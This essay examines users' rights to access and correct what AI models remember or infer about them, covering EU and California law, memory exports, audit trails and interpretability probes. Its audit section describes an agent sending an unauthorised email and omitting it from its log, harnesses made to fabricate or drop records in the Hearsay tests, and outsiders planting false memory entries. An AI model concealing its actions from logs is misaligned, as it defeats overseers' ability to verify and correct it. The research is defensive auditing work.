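The leading case on explanations, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, referred to as CK, because an automated assessment had found that she wasn't creditworthy. The credit agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The authority responsible for enforcing the ruling refused to act, so CK went to a court in Vienna, which asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to provide.

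Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought this required disclosing, at a minimum, CK's data, the formula behind the score, the value she received for each factor and the ranges that produced each value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the result.

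The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the system had used, and the complexity of the calculation did not excuse the agency from providing it.

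The Court added that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose an applicant scores 46 and needs 50. The agency could tell her that the same application from another district would have scored 53. Nora could run the same kind of counterfactual test on a memory entry, but here the agency runs it for the applicant.

A lender that used a language model to reject applicants would have difficulty with the words "actually applied". It couldn't safely rely on the model's own explanation, and would do better to compare the model's decisions with and without a particular detail.

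Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied access that would reveal one, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret, or data about other people, must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An AI company probably couldn't refuse an explanation just by calling its system confidential.

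The ruling covers only automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. These are decisions that a system makes without human involvement and that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A suggestion to cook rice has no such effect, but an automatic refusal of health insurance would be a much stronger case.

The law can also cover a company that only supplies a score. In an earlier ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, summarised by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, the Court treated the score itself as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. If an insurer relied heavily on an assistant's estimate that Nora was ill, the company that produced the estimate might therefore owe her an explanation. The law is less settled for advice that people choose to follow, such as an assistant's suggestion that they don't need a doctor.

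### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a separate right to an explanation, which can apply even if a human made the final decision. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

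Annex III includes recruitment and exam marking. It also includes creditworthiness checks, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. The organisation that uses the system has the duty to explain, so if a bank rejected Nora with the help of a language model, she would ask the bank for an explanation, not the model's developer. Article 86 gives her no right to an explanation of an ordinary conversation with an assistant.

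It is unclear when people can begin to rely on Article 86. The EU adopted amendments to the Act in June 2026, and the rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. But the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The proposed text reproduced by the law firm William Fry (2025) postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter.

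On that reading, Article 86 already applies. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so an organisation could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

### Whether the right of access will shrink

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data. Another would have given companies more grounds to refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than data protection.

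Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposal to four past cases to see how it could affect workers, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. In one case, Uber drivers had used access requests to learn how the platform matched, priced and rated them. An Amsterdam court upheld claims by the drivers in 2023. The researchers argue that the proposal would make it easier for a company to object that the drivers were only gathering evidence for a dispute.

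The member states agreed their own position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, it keeps the current definition of personal data. A company could treat an access request as excessive if it can show "an abusive intention". Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives the example of a person who sends many nearly identical requests only to harm the company. Nora's single request for her memory entries would not resemble that example.

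The Council also wants to add a provision on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name. The privacy organisation noyb believes that this would still narrow the definition, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The dispute matters less for an assistant's provider than for companies that receive coded data from others, because the provider can connect a memory entry to the user's account. An early Council draft had also dropped the Commission's changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

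None of this is law yet. In late November 2026, negotiators were still waiting for the European Parliament to adopt a position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

### False statements and data in the weights

A chatbot can also make false statements about someone who has never used it. The best-known complaints about this come from noyb, a group based in Vienna. In 2024 it complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for Max Schrems, noyb's founder. OpenAI replied that it could block certain prompts but couldn't correct the date, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. The Austrian regulator passed the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European headquarters. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed the case as pending in December 2025.

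The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison, as Fortune (2025) reported. In its *Complaint* (2025), noyb argues that OpenAI broke the GDPR's accuracy principle and wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. The Irish Data Protection Commission took over as lead regulator, and noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending in November 2026.

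The Decoder could not reproduce the false story, and without the full chat history it could not rule out that Holmen's earlier prompts had influenced the answer. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory was off. If so, no memory entry caused the mistake, and Holmen had none to correct.

Regulators have criticised OpenAI's accuracy in more general terms. A European taskforce concluded in 2024 that the company's measures were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (quoted in PYMNTS, *European Data Protection Authorities to Investigate OpenAI’s ChatGPT*). Later that year, Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations, including a breach of the accuracy principle (Chiara, 2025). OpenAI said it would appeal. Neither finding settles whether Holmen can make the company change its model.

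A Dutch user's complaint shows that getting access to training data is difficult too. In June 2023, the user asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used to train its models. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data isn't indexed by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this wouldn't find every passage about the user. It found no instance of the user's address and promised to filter the user's verified personal data out of future training. The regulator treated the complaint as settled after the user didn't respond to its final letter, so it didn't rule on whether such a search is enough.

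Regulators also disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores none. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, concluded later that year that it depends on the model.

### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act, which covers businesses above certain thresholds, is more explicit about inferences. It counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it from other personal information to create a profile of someone. The profile can concern preferences, characteristics, behaviour or abilities, so a note that Nora is a non-expert would fit well.

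In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general concluded that people can request the inferences about them that a business generated itself. A business can withhold an inference as a trade secret, but it has to show that the inference is one. The opinion doesn't bind courts, though they usually take such opinions seriously.

Since 2025 the Act has also specified that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Californians therefore have a stronger argument than Europeans that their law covers a model's weights. But a company still has to find the information, which is the practical problem in the Dutch complaint.

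California's regulations on automated decision-making took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it. These rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. As in the EU, they don't cover something like a recipe suggestion. When the rules do apply, people can ask about the system's purpose, its logic and the outcome in their own case.

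### What a data export contains

Many assistants let users download their data without a formal request. The ChatGPT exports that people donated for research contained conversations and saved memory entries, with identifiers linking the two. An export can therefore help Nora find the conversation that led to the entry "eats gluten-free".

That research examined separate notes. It doesn't show whether a current export includes the profile that ChatGPT now writes in the background, or the reasoning behind old answers. If an item is missing from an export, the company may still hold it.

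Whether a data download includes inferences can depend on its legal purpose. Article 20 of the GDPR lets people take their data to another service, but it covers only the data they provided themselves, and European guidelines exclude inferences. A download tool built for Article 20 could therefore leave out an inference such as "may have a health condition", while a full answer to an Article 15 request would have to include it unless an exception applied.

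### What Nora could request

| Belief | Can she get a copy under the GDPR? | Can she have it corrected? |
|---|---|---|
| "Eats gluten-free" in the memory store | Yes | Yes, if it is wrong about her |
| Possible illness, written in a profile | Very probably | Probably, though the company may defend it as a recorded guess |
| Possible illness, written in a saved reasoning trace | Probably the sentences about her | Unsettled |
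| Non-expert judgement, held only in activations | No, in practice | No, in practice |

The reasoning trace is the hardest of the written items to classify. "She may be unwell" is an assessment of Nora, so under the Nowak ruling she has a good claim to that sentence if the company has kept it. The company could rely on an earlier case, *YS and Others* (2014), where the Court held that the legal analysis in a residence file was not personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. By analogy, general reasoning about which foods are easy to digest might fall outside her request. The company might also claim the trace is a trade secret, but the Austrian ruling suggests that it would have to let a regulator or court decide.

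There is normally no record of the judgement that Nora is a non-expert left to copy by the time her request arrives, and the GDPR's preamble advises companies not to keep personal data just to answer possible requests. Whether activations count as personal data while the model computes an answer is an open question, but settling it would hardly help her.

Nora's position would change if the company ran a probe on her conversations and stored the result. A database entry reading "Non-expert, 75 percent" would be an assessment linked to her account, much like CK's credit profile, and she could ask for a copy.

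## How audit records compare with reading the model's internals

If Nora asks a company for her data, the copy she receives shows what the company holds about her now. It may not show how an entry got its current wording, or whether the assistant used it in an answer last June. For that she needs an audit record, a log the system writes as it stores, changes and uses information.

An audit record covers only events that a program logged. It omits the model's judgement that Nora is a non-expert, because that judgement exists only in activations. A probe may detect the judgement, but it can't trace a memory entry to the message it came from.

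### What a useful record contains

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, define an audit trail as a chronological record of events and decisions that makes later tampering evident. In one of their scenarios, a customer takes out a mortgage recommended by a bank's chatbot and later learns that it was unsuitable. The bank's investigators need to know which version of the model made the recommendation, and what instructions and settings it was using. Many organisations have these details only in scattered configuration files, logs and emails.

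A user would need the same details, along with the history of each memory entry. A useful record of one answer would contain:

- the time of each event
- who or what wrote the entry, such as the user, the model, a background process or an outside source
- the text before and after each change
- the message, file or earlier entry that prompted the change
- the model version and its settings
- the entries that the product placed in the context window, with the rest of the input
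- the answer

Some research designs already attach much of this to each entry. *MemLineage* (2026) records each entry's writer, the time it was written, and the earlier entries it derives from. It also stores short fingerprints of the entry's source and of the text the model was using when it wrote the entry. Each entry has one of four trust levels, which separate trusted material from outside material.

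The system has to save details such as a memory entry's origin when it writes the entry. If the origin isn't preserved, an auditor can inspect only the current text, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory. The survey also calls existing work on audit sparse and shallow.

### Tracing one wrong answer

Suppose that in June, Nora asks an assistant where to go for pizza. The assistant replies that ordinary pizza isn't safe with coeliac disease and suggests a noodle bar. Nora doesn't have coeliac disease; the gluten-free dinners she asked about in March were for her brother.

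An audit record might contain these events, all of them invented:

| Time | Writer | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 00:20 | Model, during a chat | Created entry 17, "Eats gluten-free" | Nora's request for a week of dinners |
| 8 March, 04:00 | Background process | Changed entry 17 from "Eats gluten-free" to "Has coeliac disease" | Entry 17 and Nora's message about a hospital appointment |
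| 12 June, 18:05 | Product | Placed entries 17 and 23 ("Lives near the station") in the context window | Nora's question about pizza |
| 12 June, 18:05 | Model, version B | Suggested the noodle bar | The full input, saved with the record |

Nora can work backwards from the answer. The product supplied entry 17, which the background process had rewritten in March. The process relied on two messages, neither of which mentions coeliac disease. Without the earlier wording, she would see only "Has coeliac disease" and might wonder whether she had once typed it.

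The record also helps her decide how to fix the error. If she only deletes the entry, the background process could combine the same two messages again, so she should also tell the assistant that her brother is the one who avoids gluten.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that only influence it. A false memory item can cause an action "while supporting nothing", as entry 17 does here. A record therefore needs one link from the answer to the entry and another from the entry to its source. The first link shows Nora what the model had in its input, and the second shows her how weak the grounds for the entry were.

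The record doesn't prove that entry 17 changed the answer. In this case the wording of the reply leaves little doubt, but in others the company would have to run the question again without the entry to check. If the record includes the full input, the model version and the settings, the company can do a fair rerun for as long as it keeps that version running.

### What today's products record

Anthropic states that the audit log for Claude's Team and Enterprise plans records when an owner turns memory on or off for the whole organisation. The usual logging of access to conversations also covers memory entries. However, "individual member memory edits aren't logged." If an employee corrected a memory entry, the log wouldn't show what the entry said before.

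Turning memory off for an organisation immediately deletes every member's entries. The audit log would show when the owner did this, but nobody could use it to recover what Claude had remembered about each person. An administrator's earlier data export might help, since exports include memory entries, but it would show only the entries that existed at the time of the export, not any later changes.

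Privacy is a good reason to leave members' edits out of the log. If Nora removed a sentence about her health, a complete log could preserve it where her employer might read it. A record that she could open but her employer couldn't would avoid this, but it would be a separate feature from a company audit log.

ChatGPT's Sources list comes closer to showing which entries the model received, but it may be incomplete and may not match a business's own retrieval logs. VentureBeat advises businesses to decide in advance which record to trust. Malcolm Harkins of the security company HiddenLayer told VentureBeat that the feature was "directionally useful but insufficient on its own".

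A business's retrieval log and Sources can disagree without either being wrong. The log covers documents that the business's own software fetched, while Sources can include a user's past chats and saved memories. For the same document, the log is probably better evidence, because ordinary software recorded the fetch as it happened.

A complete record would also help when an assistant ignores what it has stored. In *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, Joshi (2025) describes repeatedly telling ChatGPT to ask her questions one at a time. ChatGPT saved several versions of this preference but didn't reliably follow it. Either the product didn't give the model the saved preference, or the model received it and didn't follow it. These faults need different fixes, but Joshi couldn't tell from the memory page which one had occurred.

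### Altered, missing and false records

Outsiders can sometimes cause an assistant to store false entries that read like ordinary ones, so even a user who reads the memory page carefully could miss them. A record of each entry's source helps because an entry attributed to Nora should trace back to one of her messages, though a traceable entry can still be false.

Integrity is a separate matter. It concerns whether anyone has changed the record since the system wrote it. A common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing even one letter produces a different fingerprint. For each event $e_i$, the system computes

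$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

so every fingerprint depends on the event and on the fingerprint before it. Suppose an employee later edits the event of 8 March to make it look as if Nora had typed "I have coeliac disease". The fingerprint $h_2$ no longer matches, and neither do $h_3$ and $h_4$.

The employee could hide the edit by recalculating all the fingerprints after it. The chain therefore protects Nora only if someone outside the company has kept an earlier value of $h_4$ to compare. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that an append-only log under the operator's control can reveal tampering, but users still have to trust the operator. The paper proposes publishing fingerprints on a blockchain and mentions trusted timestamping services as an alternative. A company could also email Nora the latest fingerprint each month.

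No arrangement of this kind shows that the log is complete. If the system never recorded the rewrite of entry 17, the remaining events would still form a valid chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system for tamper-evident logs, lists completeness as a "non-goal". That system guarantees the integrity of the events it receives, but some events may never reach it.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain would expose false records in a coding agent's log. The researchers added the chain to the harness, the software that runs the agent and writes its log, and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

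Records can also have gaps when nobody is trying to deceive. The harness SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, the harness rejected the reply and didn't record the reply or the rejection. For this and one similar reason, records from 19 of 28 unmodified runs lacked tool calls that the model had made. The logs looked orderly, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a separate record.

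### Why a second record is needed

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) compares two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the other, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of its log. The logs are identical, so no analysis of them can establish that the agent always had permission.

According to Zhao and colleagues, anyone who wants to check a claim about an agent must first settle the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Suppose the claim is that Nora's assistant stored nothing about her health in March while sensitive topics were off. The event of 8 March contradicts it. If the log had no such event, the correct verdict would be "undecidable" unless other evidence showed that the log had captured every change to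 memory.

This makes it easier to detect misconduct by a company than to rule it out. It also gives a company that behaves well a reason to want an independent record.

Dai and colleagues built such a record for coding agents. Their test environment logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, then compared that log with the harness's own. Events missing from the harness's log were omissions, and events found only there were fabrications. In the strictest test, for which the researchers fixed the rules before any of the records existed, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. With a sample that small, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3.5 percent, but the method does much better than any hash chain can.

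*HANSARD* (2026) proposes similar checks for memory. Separate programs would number every call to the model and every write to memory as it happens. If the log skips from event 41 to event 43, an auditor knows that event 42 is missing. The numbering can't reveal events that bypass these programs.

These designs are harder to apply to consumer assistants. The argument by Zhao and colleagues and the *Hearsay* tests both require an independent record, written by something the audited system doesn't control. Dai and colleagues found that the model provider's stored copy of each call matched their log exactly, so the provider could supply that record when a different party runs the agent. This might suit an OpenClaw user who connects it to a hosted model. With ChatGPT or Claude, one company runs the memory, the product and the model, so an independent record would have to come from a separate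 team or an outside body.

Nora can keep her own record of her messages and the replies, which would let her challenge a log that misquoted her. But she has no copy of what else the product placed in the context window.

Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none produced a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, but Zhao and colleagues note that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

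### Which method answers which question

| Question | Memory page | Audit record | Reasoning text | Internal probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system store? | Yes if it shows stored text, partly if it shows a summary | Yes, including earlier wording | Only what the model happens to mention | No |
| Where did an entry come from? | Rarely | Yes, if the system saved the source when it wrote the entry | Sometimes, but the model may get it wrong | No |
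| Did the product supply it to the model? | No | Yes | Probably, if the model quotes it | Not reliably |
| Did it change the answer? | No | Not alone, but the record allows a rerun without the entry | Sometimes, with important omissions | Not alone, but steering can provide evidence |
| What did the model infer without storing it? | No | No, unless the record includes the reasoning | Sometimes | An estimate, for attributes that someone chose to test |

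No column contains a direct answer to the fourth question, because whether something mattered depends on what would have happened without it. *Always-On Agents* describes the memory sandbox, an interface that lets people edit an agent's memories and trace how its behaviour changes. The sandbox comes closest to giving ordinary users the answer, since they can see both the entry and its effect.

### The case for records

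Audit records are exact about the events they contain. A statement such as "The product supplied entry 17 at 18:05" is either true or false, whereas a probe reading of 75 percent needs interpretation. Recording events also adds little delay. *Agent Flight Recorder* aims to add less than a millisecond per event, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to write a reply.

Ordinary people can also use audit records. Joshi argues that people can intuitively understand how memory shapes an assistant's behaviour, which is much less true of training data or a model's weights. She considers users the experts on their own lives and thinks they should therefore have more control over what assistants remember. Nora needs no training to see that a request for dinners doesn't justify the entry "Has coeliac disease". Lin similarly recommends explicit memory layers that people can audit,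 with separate policies for the weights, the context window and external storage.

One objection to audit records is that a thorough one is itself a detailed file on the user. If Nora deletes "Has coeliac disease", a log of text before and after each change still contains it. The log could keep only a fingerprint of the deleted sentence, but the sentence is short enough that someone could guess it and check the guess against the fingerprint. The system could prevent this by adding a random number to the sentence before computing the fingerprint, then deleting that number along with the text. Nora could then prove that an entry had existed, but not what it said. Zhao and colleagues recommend that independent records contain only the fields needed for a verdict, with limits on who can read them and for how long.

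More fundamentally, better logging can't recover an inference that the system never put into words. A company could record every entry perfectly and still have no record that its model treated Nora as a non-expert in every answer.

### The case for reading internals

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outside auditors need more than the ability to ask a model questions. They distinguish several kinds of access:

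| Access | What the auditor can examine |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen inputs |
| Grey-box | Answers and some internal information, such as certain activations |
| White-box | The whole model, including weights and activations, with the ability to train it further |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, training data, code and details of how the company uses the model |

A memory log fits best in the last row, so in these terms records and probes are complementary kinds of access.

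Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which the model does or doesn't do this. The researchers say that if a classifier couldn't tell from the model's activations which side a user was on, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way.

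The logic is sound, but such a result would be rare. When a user writes "I'm a conservative", the activations will almost certainly contain that information, whether or not it affects the answer. If a classifier fails to find it, the result is also ambiguous, since a better classifier might have succeeded. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

A probe's errors matter more when the belief it detects is uncommon. Suppose a model suspects illness in 50 of every 1,000 conversations, and a probe detects 90 percent of those suspicions but also flags 10 percent of the other conversations. It would flag 45 conversations correctly and 95 wrongly, so only 32 percent of its flags would be correct. An auditor who knows these error rates could correct for them and still estimate how often the model suspects illness, but a flag would be a poor basis for telling Nora that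 the assistant thinks she is ill.

Users would also have to trust whoever built the probe and chose its labels. Outside auditors could reduce that dependence if companies gave them access to the model. Casper and colleagues suggest interfaces that let auditors run tests on a model without copying its weights, or secure rooms where auditors could work on the company's premises. They compare the secure rooms to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities.

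*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends the simpler tests, calling black-box access the minimum for an informative audit because the answers an auditor collects show how the system behaves. The argument is strong for questions about effects. If Nora gets more technical answers after writing "I'm a pharmacist", she has learned something useful without knowing how the model represents her. But the test doesn't show what the model assumed about her before, and she had to suspect that assumption before she could test for it.

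### Seeing and knowing

In *Seeing without knowing*, first published in 2016, Ananny and Crawford question an assumption behind both approaches, arguing that people too easily equate seeing inside a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal, and *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) summarises several of them. Transparency depends on a system staying the same while people examine it, and it can give them false confidence in something too complex to understand. The 2025 paper also cites research in which too much information made people worse at noticing a system's errors.

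A background process may rewrite the profile in an assistant's memory overnight, so what Nora read on Sunday may not be what the model receives on Monday. She could also have thousands of logged events without knowing which ones mattered. A dashboard reading of "non-expert, 75 percent" is shorter, but she may trust it more than she should.

The *Hearsay* experiments measured how well people and models can work out what happened from a record. Three language models given a coding agent's record correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74 to 91 percent of runs, compared with at most 17 percent when they were given only the final code.

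The same readers were much worse at judging the record itself. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in a record, Claude Sonnet 5 detected 49 percent of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the clean records. Human readers, by majority vote, detected 37 percent and wrongly flagged 10 percent. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence rested on anything beyond the agent's own statements. These were careful alterations to records of programming work, so the figures may not apply to a short list of memories. The results still support Ananny and Crawford's argument, because the readers could see everything in the record but often couldn't tell whether to believe it.

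Governing a system also requires some power over it. Nora can learn what went wrong by reading the event of 8 March, but to solve her problem she also needs to be able to correct the entry or stop the process from repeating the mistake.

### Using each method to check the other

An audit record can make a probe reading easier to interpret. Suppose a probe gives "user is ill" a reading of 80 percent for the June conversation. The record shows that the context window contained "Has coeliac disease", so the probe may simply have detected those words. The company could use the record to rebuild the input without entry 17 and run the probe again. If the reading fell to 10 percent, the entry was probably responsible, and correcting it should help. If the reading stayed at 70 percent, something else in the input, perhaps the wording of Nora's question, would also be producing it.

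A probe can also help explain what a record shows. In Joshi's case, a log might show that ChatGPT received her preference for one question at a time and still asked several. A probe could test whether the activations contained the preference when the model began its answer. If they did, the model had the information but didn't act on it. If the probe didn't find the preference, it may have had too little effect among everything else in the input, although a better probe might still find it.

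Such a check would need its own audit record. To let anyone repeat it, the company would have to save the probe's version, the layer and token it read, and its known error rates.
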